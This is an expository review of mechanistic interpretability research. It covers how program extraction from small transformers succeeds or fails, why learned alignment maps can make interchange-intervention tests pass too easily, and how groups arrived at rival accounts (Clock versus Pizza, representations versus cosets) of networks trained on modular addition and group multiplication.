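At the separator, a special rule makes the program output the first number, 14. With 14 as the current token, line 3 looks for a position whose record is 14. That position holds 23, so the program outputs 23. Likewise, 23 leads to 6, and 6 leads to 9. When the current token is 9, the match is the separator, which is not a number to copy, so a constant bias toward the end marker ends the output.

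This is the induction circuit, which the method found without a manual search. Zhou and colleagues had proposed this algorithm for the task before anyone extracted it, so the result confirms a prediction. The program shows why the numbers must be unique. If 14 occurred twice, line 3 would select two positions and line 4 would average the numbers found there.

For lists where single numbers can repeat but pairs cannot, the method extracted two different programs from the same network at different stages of training. After 3,300 steps, the network matched the current and previous tokens with two separate selectors and added the scores. Later, the network used an MLP to combine three neighbouring tokens into one variable and matched on that. Its accuracy hardly changed, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the switch.

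### The bracket program

Another network learned strings with one kind of bracket, nested up to four deep. Here a stands for an opening bracket and b for a closing one, and the network has to give all the symbols that could come next. The program averages all the tokens so far with equal weight, which gives the shares of a, b and the start marker. An MLP then applies three rules:

- a may come next if share(a) − share(b) < 4 × share(start)
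- b may come next if share(a) > share(b)
- the string may end if share(a) = share(b)

After aaaa, the shares are 4/5 for a, 0 for b and 1/5 for the start marker. The difference between a and b is 4/5, which has reached the limit of 4 × 1/5, so a fifth opening bracket can't follow. After aab, the difference is 1/4 and the limit is 1, so either bracket may follow but the string can't end.

There is always exactly one start marker, so its share gives the network the weight of one bracket at the current length. The bracket circuit that Gao and colleagues found in a sparse model compared an average with a threshold and failed on long lists. This program's limit instead shrinks along with the shares. The differences still become small, though. One bracket in a string of 150 changes them by less than 0.01, so a real MLP could eventually fail to distinguish them.

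The three rules are the researchers' interpretation of the MLP's behaviour on sample inputs, and no library function replaced the MLP. The flat attention is consistent with Wen and colleagues' finding that attention patterns need not reveal a stack, although a single kind of bracket requires only a counter. The programs for depth limits of 2 and 12 are more complicated because their attention gives a and b unequal weight.

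### How often it worked

Huang and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with one, two or four layers on inputs of up to about 50 tokens, then tested them on inputs of up to 150. For each task they kept the model that generalised best and counted it as length-generalising if it was at least 90% accurate on lengths from 101 to 150. Decompilation succeeded if some program matched the network on at least 90% of random inputs up to length 150. To match on an input, the program had to make the same prediction as the network at every position that counted in training.

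| | Generalised and decompiled | Generalised but not decompiled | Did not generalise or decompile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Formal languages | 9 | 5 | 3 |

The eight algorithmic successes included sorting, counting from one number to another, and several kinds of copying. The three failures were parity, binary addition, and copying strings with many repetitions. For the most frequent letter, a four-layer model started with 16,201,616 lines and a one-layer model with 56, but both ended up with the same three-line program.

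Some of the successes with formal languages provide little evidence of how transformers combine information. For strings made entirely of 1s, the extracted program is a constant. For two other languages, it is a table that maps the current symbol to the symbols that may follow, and it uses no attention. The remaining six programs are more informative. One recognises strings of an even number of a's by comparing the current position with that of the start marker.

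Huang and colleagues also trained ten models from different random starting points on each of the eight algorithmic tasks. On the most-frequent-letter task, all ten gave the same program, although pruning left seven different graphs. A program doesn't specify which layer or head performs a step, so it can stay the same when the circuit changes. This fits the finding by Bayat Makou and colleagues that different circuits can do the same job. Agreement was weaker on harder tasks. Seven models that copied unique numbers gave three programs, and nine that reversed them gave four.

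### What a 90% match leaves out

A program could pass the test and still be wrong about a whole class of inputs. The test lengths for most tasks were spread evenly up to 150, so a program that failed on every string longer than 135 could still reach 90%. It could also miss a second mechanism that the network uses only for unusual strings. Most of the published programs exceed the 90% threshold, with an average match of 95%, and the depth-4 bracket program reaches 99%. The sorting program is right at the threshold. In two cases, replacing operations with library entries lowered the match to 80% and 86%, though another model trained on the same task gave a program that stayed above 90%.

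The scores for the copying program are hard to reconcile. Huang and colleagues report that the program answered essentially every test string correctly and that the network was at least 99% accurate in every length range. If both figures applied to the same strings, the program and the network would agree on at least 98% of them. The reported match is only 94%, so the figures may come from different samples.

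The method also trains parts of the program to match the network's outputs: the constants that replace pruned connections, the scale of each layer norm, and the new MLPs that replace any MLP it splits. Some of the match could therefore come from this training rather than from steps that the original network performs. Huang and colleagues reply that they still compare the final program with the original network, including its real layer norms. But that comparison covers only outputs, so it does not rule out that the pruned parts of the network computed part of the result in another way.

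This evidence is still stronger than the evidence for a machine extracted with L*, because the variables come from paths in the network itself. A more direct test of the copying program would change the record at 23 from "14" to "6" and check whether the network then writes 23 after 6.

### Why an extraction can fail

Huang and colleagues interpret most failures as evidence that the network has no short program to extract, because it relies on memorised cases or rough heuristics. They acknowledge that the method can also miss an existing program if the layer norm assumption fails or an MLP can't be split, but they consider this uncommon.

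It looks less rare in the formal languages, where five of the 14 models that generalised could not be decompiled. The layer norm mattered in all five. One of them had learned brackets up to three deep and made no errors at any tested length. A short program for this language exists, because changing the 4 in the depth-4 program to a 3 produces one. We can't tell from the failed extraction whether the network computes the answer differently or follows nearly the same steps and uses its layer norm for one of them.

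Another of the five had learned a language that requires remembering the last symbol of a certain kind. According to theory, C-RASP, a dialect that only counts and compares, can't express this language, so the failure to find a short program was expected. Surprisingly, the network still did well on long strings. Huang and colleagues suggest that their random test strings may have been too easy.

They also pruned the failed models with the original layer norms kept. Most still needed a large share of their connections to reach a 90% match, so the layer norm is probably not the only obstacle for most of them. However, pruning whole components would not reveal a short program spread across many heads.

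### How much the choice of language explains

The networks that generalised to longer inputs were mostly the ones that could be decompiled, which Huang and colleagues take as support for Zhou and colleagues' conjecture. D-RASP can also express solutions that don't generalise, because the exact rewriting covers any GPT-2-style transformer that meets the layer norm assumption, so the link can't be explained by the language excluding such solutions. Part of the language is, however, more closely connected to generalisation. Huang and colleagues prove that, if values are rounded and tables meet a technical condition, D-RASP programs without pos compute exactly the same functions as C-RASP, which earlier theory had linked to length generalisation.

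The success criterion probably contributes more to the link. A program must be short and match the network on inputs up to length 150. A network that fails beyond length 50 may give erratic outputs on longer inputs, which a short program can hardly reproduce. Such a network could run a simple algorithm on short inputs and still count as impossible to decompile.

Huang and colleagues checked this with six models that were at least 99.4% accurate on the training lengths but did badly on long inputs. When they required a match only up to length 50, they could decompile three of the six. For the other three, the match was still close to zero once the layer norms were made linear. So the length of the test inputs explains some of the failures, but a network can be accurate on short inputs without yielding a short program for them. The researchers add that a program that matches only short inputs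 would not explain why the network fails on long ones.

The repeated training runs also test the link between generalising and being decompilable, since they include models that were not picked for generalising well. On five of the eight tasks, the number of models that generalised equalled the number that could be decompiled. On a task that combines three majority votes, two of the ten models could be decompiled, though none generalised. On copying with unique pairs, all ten generalised but only seven could be decompiled. On reversing a list, eight generalised and nine could be decompiled. The link holds in these experiments, but more loosely than the results for the selected models suggest.

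The best parity model was 94% accurate on the training lengths and 63% accurate on the longest inputs. In Liu and colleagues' account, such networks count the 1s and have little training on unfamiliar totals. That could explain the drop in accuracy, but decompilation produced no program for parity, so it neither confirmed nor contradicted the account.

### From single tasks to language models

All of these models were small, and each learned one task. They also used absolute positions, meaning that each place in the input has its own learned vector, while most modern language models encode position differently. Huang and colleagues chose this design because the theory of length generalisation is most developed for it. They note that many of the extracted programs don't use positions.

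Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a short program could describe a whole language model, which must handle grammar, facts and many kinds of task. But they suggest that a language model might contain short programs for particular tasks, and point to induction heads, which do the same thing as the copying program. To extract such a program, a researcher would have to separate the task from everything else the model does and choose the inputs on which the program must match the model. They leave this for future work.

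## When an intervention test passes too easily

Much of the evidence so far comes from interchange interventions, and many researchers learn the alignment map for these tests through training. If training can choose from a wide enough range of maps, it may find one that makes a network pass the test for a program it doesn't run.

### Two routes to the same result

Causal abstraction is a formal definition of what it means for a network to run an algorithm. An experimenter can change the network's activations, let it run, and translate the result into the algorithm's terms. Alternatively, they can translate the change first, make it in the algorithm, and run that. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if the two routes always agree. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write this as

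τ(Run(network with change i)) = Run(algorithm with change ω(i))

where τ translates states and ω translates changes.

One of their examples is a small hand-built network for a simplified version of the task with two pairs of shapes. The input is two pairs of bits, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or both differ. The algorithm has two Boolean variables, one for whether each pair matches. For input bits x1 to x4, the first layer of the network has four units:

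H1 = max(0, x1 − x2), H2 = max(0, x2 − x1), H3 = max(0, x3 − x4), H4 = max(0, x4 − x3)

Under the alignment map, the first pair matches if H1 = H2, and the second matches if H3 = H4. We can then copy H1 and H2 from a source run into a base run.

| Run | H1, H2, H3, H4 | First pair matches | Second pair matches | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 10 and 00 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | No | Yes | No |
| Source, 11 and 01 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | Yes | No | No |
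| Base with H1 and H2 from the source | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Making the change in the algorithm gives the same result. In the base run its variables are "no" and "yes", and changing the first to "yes" makes the answer "yes". A wrong map would fail. For example, a map in which H1 = 0 always means that the first pair matches would be wrong about the input 01 and 00 even without a swap.

### Learning a rotation

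Trained networks rarely give each variable its own neurons. Suppose two variables p and q, each equal to 1 or −1, share two neurons that hold p + q and p − q. The base run, with p = 1 and q = −1, has activations (0, 2). The source run, with p = −1 and q = 1, has activations (0, −2). Copying the first neuron's activation from the source run into the base run changes nothing, while copying the second changes both variables. The sum of the two activations is 2p and their difference is 2q, so rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each variable its own axis and lets us swap p alone.

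Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such a rotation by training. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in a general form. With a rotation R, it works as follows.

1. Choose a layer, a variable of the algorithm, and the number k of coordinates that will hold it.
2. Take a base and a source input, and work out what the algorithm would answer on the base if the variable had its value from the source.
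3. Multiply both activation vectors by R, replace the first k coordinates of the base's vector with the source's, multiply by the inverse of R, and let the network finish.
4. Adjust R, but not the network, to make the algorithm's answer more probable.
5. After many such pairs, measure interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on pairs not used for training.

In step 4, the experimenter trains the map to pass the same kind of test that is later used as evidence. The held-out pairs in step 5 can expose a map that has memorised particular pairs, but not one that produces the predicted answers in a way the network never uses.

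### Causal scrubbing

DAS can show that a network uses a variable without explaining the rest of the computation. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a stricter test of the whole explanation. The experimenter randomises everything that should be irrelevant under the hypothesis and checks that the answer stays the same. Geiger, Harding and Icard group these "resampling ablations" with interchange interventions, although the experimenter is not changing a variable and predicting a new answer.

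For the base input 10 and 00, all that matters about the first pair under the hypothesis is that it differs, so H1 and H2 can come from any input whose first pair differs, such as one that starts with 01. H3 and H4 can likewise come from any input whose second pair matches. The answer should still be "no". To test a claim that H1 alone records the first comparison, the experimenter would also replace H2 at random, and the answer would often change. In larger networks, the experimenter repeats this layer by layer back to the input, then measures how much of the network's performance remains.

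Causal scrubbing penalises a hypothesis for leaving something out, but not for including too much. The hypothesis that every detail of the input matters passes trivially, because the only permitted replacement comes from the same input.

### A map that does the work itself

The definition of causal abstraction allows the map to be any reversible redescription of the activations, not just a rotation. Geiger, Harding and Icard use a second circuit to show why this could be a problem. The circuit solves the same task with two internal variables. D1 records whether the first pair matches, but no later step uses it. D2 holds the final answer, computed directly from all four bits.

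No variable in this circuit records whether the second pair matches. But the second pair matches exactly when D1 and D2 agree, so a reversible map can replace D2 with the result of comparing the second pair. Under this map, the circuit counts as running the algorithm with two separate comparisons. To change the first comparison, the experimenter has to fix D1 and rewire D2 to depend only on the last two bits. Geiger, Harding and Icard ask whether anyone would want to say this circuit runs the algorithm.

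Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove a much more general result. Any algorithm for a task passes every interchange intervention on any network, under some reversible map, if five conditions hold:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activations that would make the network give it.
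- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network already solves the task.

The proof builds a map that works like an enormous lookup table. Different inputs produce different activations, so each activation vector identifies its input. The map gives each vector new coordinates, any one of which is enough to identify the whole input. Any variable of any algorithm can then be read from any coordinate.

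Swapping one of these coordinates between two runs creates a mixed vector that no ordinary run produces. The map has to turn this vector back into activations, and it can be defined to use any activation vector that isn't already taken. It can therefore use one that makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires. There are always enough of these left, because the mixed vectors are countable and uncountably many activation vectors lead to each answer.

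The network passes because the map already contains the right answer to every swap. The two-state machine, the counting program and the tree for parity would all pass on the same network if it were large enough to hold their variables.

The conditions are mostly plausible for language models, though not exactly true. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the second condition, but they assume numbers of unlimited precision. The third condition can fail in theory, because some networks can't produce every output. The theorem also shows only that a suitable map exists, not that training can find it or that a map trained on some inputs will work on others.

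### High scores on untrained networks

Sutter, Minder and colleagues ran DAS with both rotations and nonlinear maps, using small reversible neural networks for the latter. Their first network had three layers of 16 neurons and had learned the task with two pairs, using vectors instead of bits. With rotations, IIA for the algorithm with two comparisons fell sharply in the third layer, which would suggest that the variables are easier to find in earlier layers. With a nonlinear map, IIA was nearly perfect in all three layers, so the variables' apparent location depended on the type of map. On a network with random weights, the most complex map still reached an IIA of over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

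They then tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the indirect-object task. The proposed algorithm records in one variable whether the first or the second name is repeated, then outputs the other name. Only the 160M and 410M models had learned the task. Yet nonlinear maps gave perfect IIA on randomly initialised models of every size. An untrained model can't be running an algorithm for choosing between names, so the map must have supplied it. This result goes further than the theorem, which covers only networks that solve the task.

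They also followed the 410M model through training. It began to learn the task around step 3,000, but the largest nonlinear map had a nearly perfect IIA from the start of training. With rotations, IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy and neared perfect only at the end. This makes rotations look more trustworthy, although Sutter, Minder and colleagues say they can't justify that intuition formally. They add that IIA with rotations was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a rotation may learn part of the task.

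The exception was an algorithm that stores a copy of the first vector and then computes the answer in a single step. Its IIA stayed near 50% with every type of map. The researchers think the nonlinear map was too small, because the first vector seems recoverable from the activations. A low score can therefore also reflect a limit of the map.

Researchers therefore face a choice called the non-linear representation dilemma. If they allow only linear maps, they may miss variables that a network stores in another form. If they allow any map, the test becomes trivial, and there is no agreed principle for setting a limit in between. Nonlinear storage does occur in some small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences, which store each symbol as a direction and its position as the size of the vector along that direction. Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet found a causal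 variable stored nonlinearly in a pretrained large language model.

### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

Even with simple maps, several explanations can pass the test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks so small that they could list very large numbers of possible explanations and test each one. Their first example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two input bits is 1.

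They searched in two ways. In the first, they kept the circuits that give the right answer by themselves and looked for a logic gate to match each neuron. In the second, they started from a logical formula, such as "A or B, but not both", and looked for neurons that pass every interchange intervention for its intermediate steps.

| Search in the XOR network | Number found |
|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR perfectly | 85 |
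| Gate-by-gate interpretations per circuit, on average | 535.8 |
| Interpretations of all circuits | 45,543 |
| Placements with perfect IIA, for two formulas | 159 |

Both formulas had placements with perfect IIA, so the test did not determine which algorithm the network runs or where in the network that algorithm runs. When the researchers tested all 56 formulas of suitable depth on another XOR network, four passed.

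As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search from formulas. The search from circuits undercounted because it skipped the denser circuits. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement with perfect IIA, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the counts, but only up to about four gates. For a larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s, a search of only the last few layers found 3,209 valid circuits.

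The largest counts exaggerate how much the interpretations differ. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one XOR circuit, and these use only six ways of reading the neurons as bits. The remaining differences are between gates that differ only on combinations of values that never occur. Suppose one neuron computes "not both" and another computes "neither". "Neither" can't be true while "not both" is false, so a later neuron that combines them with OR behaves exactly like one that copies "not both". Interventions can create the missing combination, which may be one reason the search based on them left far fewer explanations.

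The 159 placements are harder to dismiss because they passed every possible swap. But XOR has only four inputs, so a complete test covers just 16 pairs of base and source inputs, and a richer task would rule out more. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem might be less serious in large language models, but argue that anyone who believes this needs to show why. Bayat Makou and colleagues found structurally different circuits in Pythia models, so a single search can't establish that a circuit is unique there either.

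### Waking a dormant path

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described how swapping part of an activation vector can mislead, even with a simple rotation. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) summarises the argument. Suppose that activations along one direction, d, differ between two kinds of input but have no effect on the output. Activations along another direction, s, at right angles to d, affect the output but never vary in normal use, so the path through s is dormant.

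Let the source and the base differ by c along d and by nothing along s. Copying the component along d does nothing, because later layers don't respond to it. Copying the component along s does nothing either, because it is the same in both runs. Now copy the component along the diagonal between them, v = (d + s)/√2. The difference along v is c/√2, so the swap adds

(c/√2) · v = (c/2) d + (c/2) s

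The swap moves the activations by c/2 along s, which can change the output. The experimenter would then conclude that v holds the variable, although the network never passes information from d to s.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024. As Sutter, Yao and colleagues recount, they argued that a genuine variable may also lie partly along directions that later layers ignore. Suppose a network stores the same bit in two neurons and the next layer reads only one. A swap along the diagonal between them changes the ignored neuron too, but the neuron that the next layer reads does carry the bit in normal use. An ignored component is therefore not enough to show that a result is an illusion. Méloux and colleagues cite another point from the reply, that an explanation found by DAS can still be used to predict and control the network's behaviour.

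The two sides are partly answering different questions. A direction that works is enough for controlling the output, but for describing the program the network normally runs, it matters whether s ever varies without intervention. Anyone can check this by measuring s over many ordinary inputs. Geiger is an author of both the reply and the published version of the original paper, so the dispute is not simply between supporters and critics of the method.

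### Linear maps can join unrelated variables

Checking for a dormant path would not catch every case, because the direction that affects the output may be active in normal use for another purpose. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. It combines a direction that separates the inputs with one that steers the output, even though the network does not connect the two. They prove that an invertible linear map can create such a feature whenever both directions exist and the inputs form tight enough groups. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

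Linear maps make this easier because they can read a variable along one direction and write it along another. If the map reads along r and writes along w, the swap changes the base activations by

(r · (source − base)) · w

For a rotation, r and w are the same unit vector, but a general invertible linear map only requires r · w = 1. With the directions from the previous example, the experimenter can choose r = d and w = d + g s for any number g. The swap then moves the activations by g × c along s, while with a rotation, it moves them at most c/2 in that direction.

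To show that this happens in a real model, Sutter, Yao and colleagues invented a grammar rule in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. Pythia-1B doesn't follow this rule, so it shouldn't contain a variable for it. They trained a map that was only slightly more flexible than a rotation, with an extra linear step on two coordinates. Swaps through this map made the subject's gender strongly affect whether the model preferred "is" or "are", more so than swaps through plain rotations did.

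A researcher could easily believe the result in their other case, which involves adding two-digit numbers. A model might keep a variable that records whether to carry a 1. For 27 + 64, swapping in the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 should then change the answer from 91 to 81. In earlier work, rotations had failed to find this variable in Llama-3.1-8B, which adds such numbers with 99.1% accuracy. The slightly more flexible map found a variable that passed the swap test well.

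Two further tests suggest that the variable is not genuine. In the first, the researchers moved activations around the map's two-dimensional plane. Sums with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the other. By contrast, in subject-verb agreement, where the variable is genuine, the inputs already lay in the regions that produced their answers. In the second test, removing the plane barely affected addition, with accuracy at 98.8% compared with an average of 99.12% after removing random planes.

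This removal test is good evidence but not proof. The drop is only slightly larger than the usual variation between random planes, and other components may compensate for what was removed, as backup heads do in GPT-2. Llama may also encode a real carry variable nonlinearly. The result shows only that a linear map's high score doesn't establish that the map has found the carry variable.

### What each remedy answers

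| Remedy | Objection it answers | What can still go wrong | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow only rotations or linear maps | The map can act as a lookup table | The map joins unrelated directions | Variables stored nonlinearly go unnoticed |
| Run the same search on a random network | The score may come from the map's flexibility | Training may create directions that a map can wrongly join | A second search for every result |
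| Test on new kinds of input | The map may have memorised its training inputs | A false link may work on the new inputs too | A failure may mean the network treats those inputs differently |
| Use swaps on which rival algorithms disagree | Several algorithms pass the same test | Nobody has thought of the right rival | A richer task and a list of rivals |
| Remove the directions found | The network may not normally use them | Backups hide the damage | Damage may also come from removing something else |

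IIA depends heavily on the choice of held-out inputs. The maps that scored perfectly on untrained Pythia models were tested on sentences that weren't in their training data. But when Sutter, Minder and colleagues used entirely different names in the training and test sentences, IIA on the test sentences was low. A map that had found a general variable encoding which name is repeated should have worked with any names.

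A random network is a good control for the flexibility of the map, but a nonsensical algorithm, such as the invented grammar rule, can be a better control for parasite features because that test uses the trained network, with all the directions that training created. If a map of the same type passes for a rule that the network plainly doesn't follow, a pass for a plausible rule is weak evidence that the network follows it.

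Swaps meant to tell rival algorithms apart work best when the map is already fixed. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used such swaps to distinguish three ways of retrieving a word. If a researcher instead trained a new map for each algorithm on the same swaps, a flexible enough map could let every algorithm pass the test.

Researchers in causal abstraction have largely accepted that the definition needs limits on the map. Geiger, Harding and Icard define running an algorithm relative to "a suitable class" of maps, and argue that the choice of class should depend on what the explanation is for. They compare the issue to Putnam and Searle's older philosophical arguments that, under loose enough definitions, nearly any physical system runs nearly any program. They think it is most useful to approach these questions through generalisation and prediction.

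They also apply three conditions for saying that part of a system represents something: the part carries the information, the system uses that information for the task, and the part could get it wrong. The direction for gender in the invented grammar task meets the first condition but not the second, since the model doesn't use gender to choose the verb's number.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the formal definition can allow more than one map between a given network and a given algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under matching interventions does not show where the network represents each variable. To support a claim about location, researchers need to add a requirement, such as a separate group of neurons for each variable.

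Sutter, Minder and colleagues recommend choosing the type of map case by case, using linear maps where there is reason to expect linear storage. Sutter, Yao and colleagues still want researchers to try more flexible maps when simple ones fail, provided they check for parasite features.

Some experiments avoid most of these problems because they don't use a learned map. Prakash and colleagues made Llama-3-70B answer "beer" by copying the whole residual stream at one token, so no training procedure could have picked out a convenient direction. But copying a whole vector can't separate two variables that the network stores in it together, which is why researchers learn a map.

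## Choosing between rival explanations of the same network

When several explanations of a network pass the same intervention test, researchers need other evidence to choose between them. Small networks trained on arithmetic are well suited to finding it, because they have only thousands of possible inputs and the mathematics of the task is fully known. Even so, different groups have studied nearly identical networks and published different algorithms for them.

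### Adding by rotation

Modular addition wraps around, as hours do on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 6 = 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 113 and worked out the algorithm the transformers had learned. It places each number at an angle on a circle and adds the angles.

1. Turn each number into the cosine and sine of its angle. The number 8 is at 240°, which gives (−0.5, −0.87), and 6 is at 180°, which gives (−1, 0).
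2. Combine them with the identities cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B. The result is (0.5, 0.87), the point at 60°.
3. Score every possible answer c by cos(A + B − C), where C is the angle of c. The answer 2 is at 60° and scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8 scores −1.

With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbours are only 3.2° apart, and an answer that is off by one would score 0.998. The network therefore uses several circles with different frequencies. At frequency k, consecutive numbers are k places apart on the circle. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by one scores only 0.71. An answer that is off by eight scores 0.998 at that frequency, but −0.99 at frequency 35. Only the correct answer scores 1 on every circle, so it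 has the highest total when the network adds the scores.

The evidence came from both weights and interventions. The weights that turn MLP activations into logits consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies. The cosine and sine of the sum explained more than 90% of the variance in the activations along these directions. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits made the network much worse. Removing everything else cut its loss (the error that training minimises) by 70%, so what the account leaves out was apparently noise.

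These networks show "grokking", in which they memorise the training examples first and handle new ones correctly only much later, here after about 10,000 passes through the data. Test accuracy did not show the rotation algorithm forming before then, but Nanda and colleagues could see it from about pass 1,400 by measuring the loss with and without the account's five frequencies.

Their account is weaker on how the MLP multiplies cosines and sines. Its neurons are ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A quadratic formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency fits 433 of the 512 neurons well, but it only describes the neurons' outputs and doesn't explain how they combine to multiply.

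### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this algorithm the Clock and found that similar networks could learn a different one, the Pizza. Both start by placing the numbers on a circle. The Pizza then takes the midpoint of the two points, which lies inside the circle.

For 8 and 6, the midpoint is (−0.75, −0.43), at an angle of 210°. All pairs whose sum is 2 on the clock have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to identify the line. Doubling the midpoint's angle gives 420°, which is equivalent to 60°, the position of 2. A network can approximate the doubling with absolute values, which ReLUs can easily compute, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. For 8 and 6, this approximation gives an angle of about 63°, which is still closest to 2.

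The Pizza's score for an answer c is

|cos((A − B)/2)| · cos(A + B − C)

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the second is the Clock's score. The midpoint is nearer the centre when the two numbers are far apart on the circle, so the Pizza's output is less certain for those pairs.

| Sum | Clock's score for 2 | Pizza's score for 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 + 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 | 1 | 0.87 |
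| 9 + 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. A network can make up for this by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another.

Zhong and colleagues compared two transformers that added numbers modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had constant attention, which gives every position the same weight. They used two measures to tell the transformers' algorithms apart.

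Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly the logit of an answer responds to small changes in the first number's vector and in the second's. The responses generally differ in the Clock, which multiplies the two inputs, and match in the Pizza, which averages them first. Gradient symmetricity was 33% with ordinary attention and 99% with constant attention. Constant attention makes a high value likely whatever algorithm the network uses, so the 99% result rules out the Clock but doesn't establish the Pizza.

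Distance irrelevance is a better test for the Pizza:

average spread of correct-answer logits among pairs with the same difference / their spread over all pairs

A low value means the logit depends mainly on the difference between the two numbers, as expected if the network uses the Pizza algorithm. The network with constant attention scored 0.17, and the one with ordinary attention scored 0.85.

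Zhong and colleagues also kept one circle at a time and removed the rest of the embedding. The network with constant attention then failed completely at certain differences between the two inputs, as expected if the midpoints fall near the centre. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in this network's logits. The Clock formula is wrong for this network but still explained about 75%, and a researcher who had not thought of the Pizza might have taken that for a fairly good fit.

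### Networks between and beyond the two

To find out what determines which algorithm a network learns, Zhong and colleagues trained networks that mixed ordinary and constant attention. Networks with mostly constant attention learned the Pizza, and those with mostly ordinary attention learned the Clock. The switch was fairly sharp, and wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention to learn the Clock. Some networks scored between the two on the measures, possibly because they ran the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

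These comparisons left out most of the networks. Among networks that learned the task, only 34% of those with one layer and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers had embeddings close enough to circles to be included. Others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of those networks for future work. The researchers also define the Pizza by its pattern of logits rather than by a particular circuit, so two networks in the Pizza group may compute that pattern differently.

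Later work has looked for what the solutions have in common. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single abstract algorithm behind inconsistent earlier results, in which one-layer MLPs used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers and transformers used far fewer. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports that recurrent networks trained on the task also rely on a small number of frequencies.

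*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) examines why training produces these frequencies in networks with two fully connected layers. It attributes them to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which some parts of a network have a head start because of their random initial weights. It uses the same mechanism to explain grokking. These papers accept the circles but revise the account of how networks combine or learn them.

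### Two accounts of group multiplication

A harder dispute concerned networks that multiply two rearrangements of five objects. This is the S5 problem with only two actions, so there are 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs. The networks had one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and separate embeddings for the left and right inputs.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, used representation theory to explain how a network combines two rearrangements, a and b. The theory assigns a matrix to each rearrangement so that multiplying matrices matches multiplying rearrangements. The rotations in the Clock are a simple example. In their account, the network looks up the matrices for a and b and multiplies them to get the matrix for ab. It then scores each possible answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the matrix for ab followed by the reverse of c. The trace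 is largest when c = ab.

In the main network, the most important matrices came from the "standard" representation of S5. In this representation, the trace equals the number of objects that ab and c put in the same place, minus one. The right answer therefore scores 4, while an answer that puts only two objects in the right place scores 1. The network also used the "sign" representation, which records only whether a permutation is even or odd.

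Scores from these two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and nearly all the neurons belonged to one or the other. Removing the part of the activations that represented the standard matrix of ab raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. But this part made up only 11% of the variance in the neurons concerned. Chughtai and colleagues worked out how ReLUs could multiply in the one-dimensional case of parity, but did not explain how the network multiplied the larger matrices.

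Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment and found no sign of matrix multiplication except for parity. They explained the networks with cosets. A coset is the set you get by multiplying every member of a smaller group within S5 by one fixed rearrangement. For example, the 24 rearrangements that send object 1 to place 3 form a coset.

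Suppose a neuron checks whether the product sends object 1 to place 5. The rearrangement applied first sends object 1 to some place j, and the other moves whatever is at some place j′ to place 5, so the product sends object 1 to place 5 exactly when j = j′. The neuron adds a number for j from the list 4, 2, 0, −2, −4 to a number for j′ from the list −4, −2, 0, 2, 4, and the total is zero exactly when the places match. A ReLU also outputs zero for negative totals, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. If either neuron is active, the product doesn't send object 1 to place 5. Twenty-five such checks, one for each object and place, are enough to identify any rearrangement.

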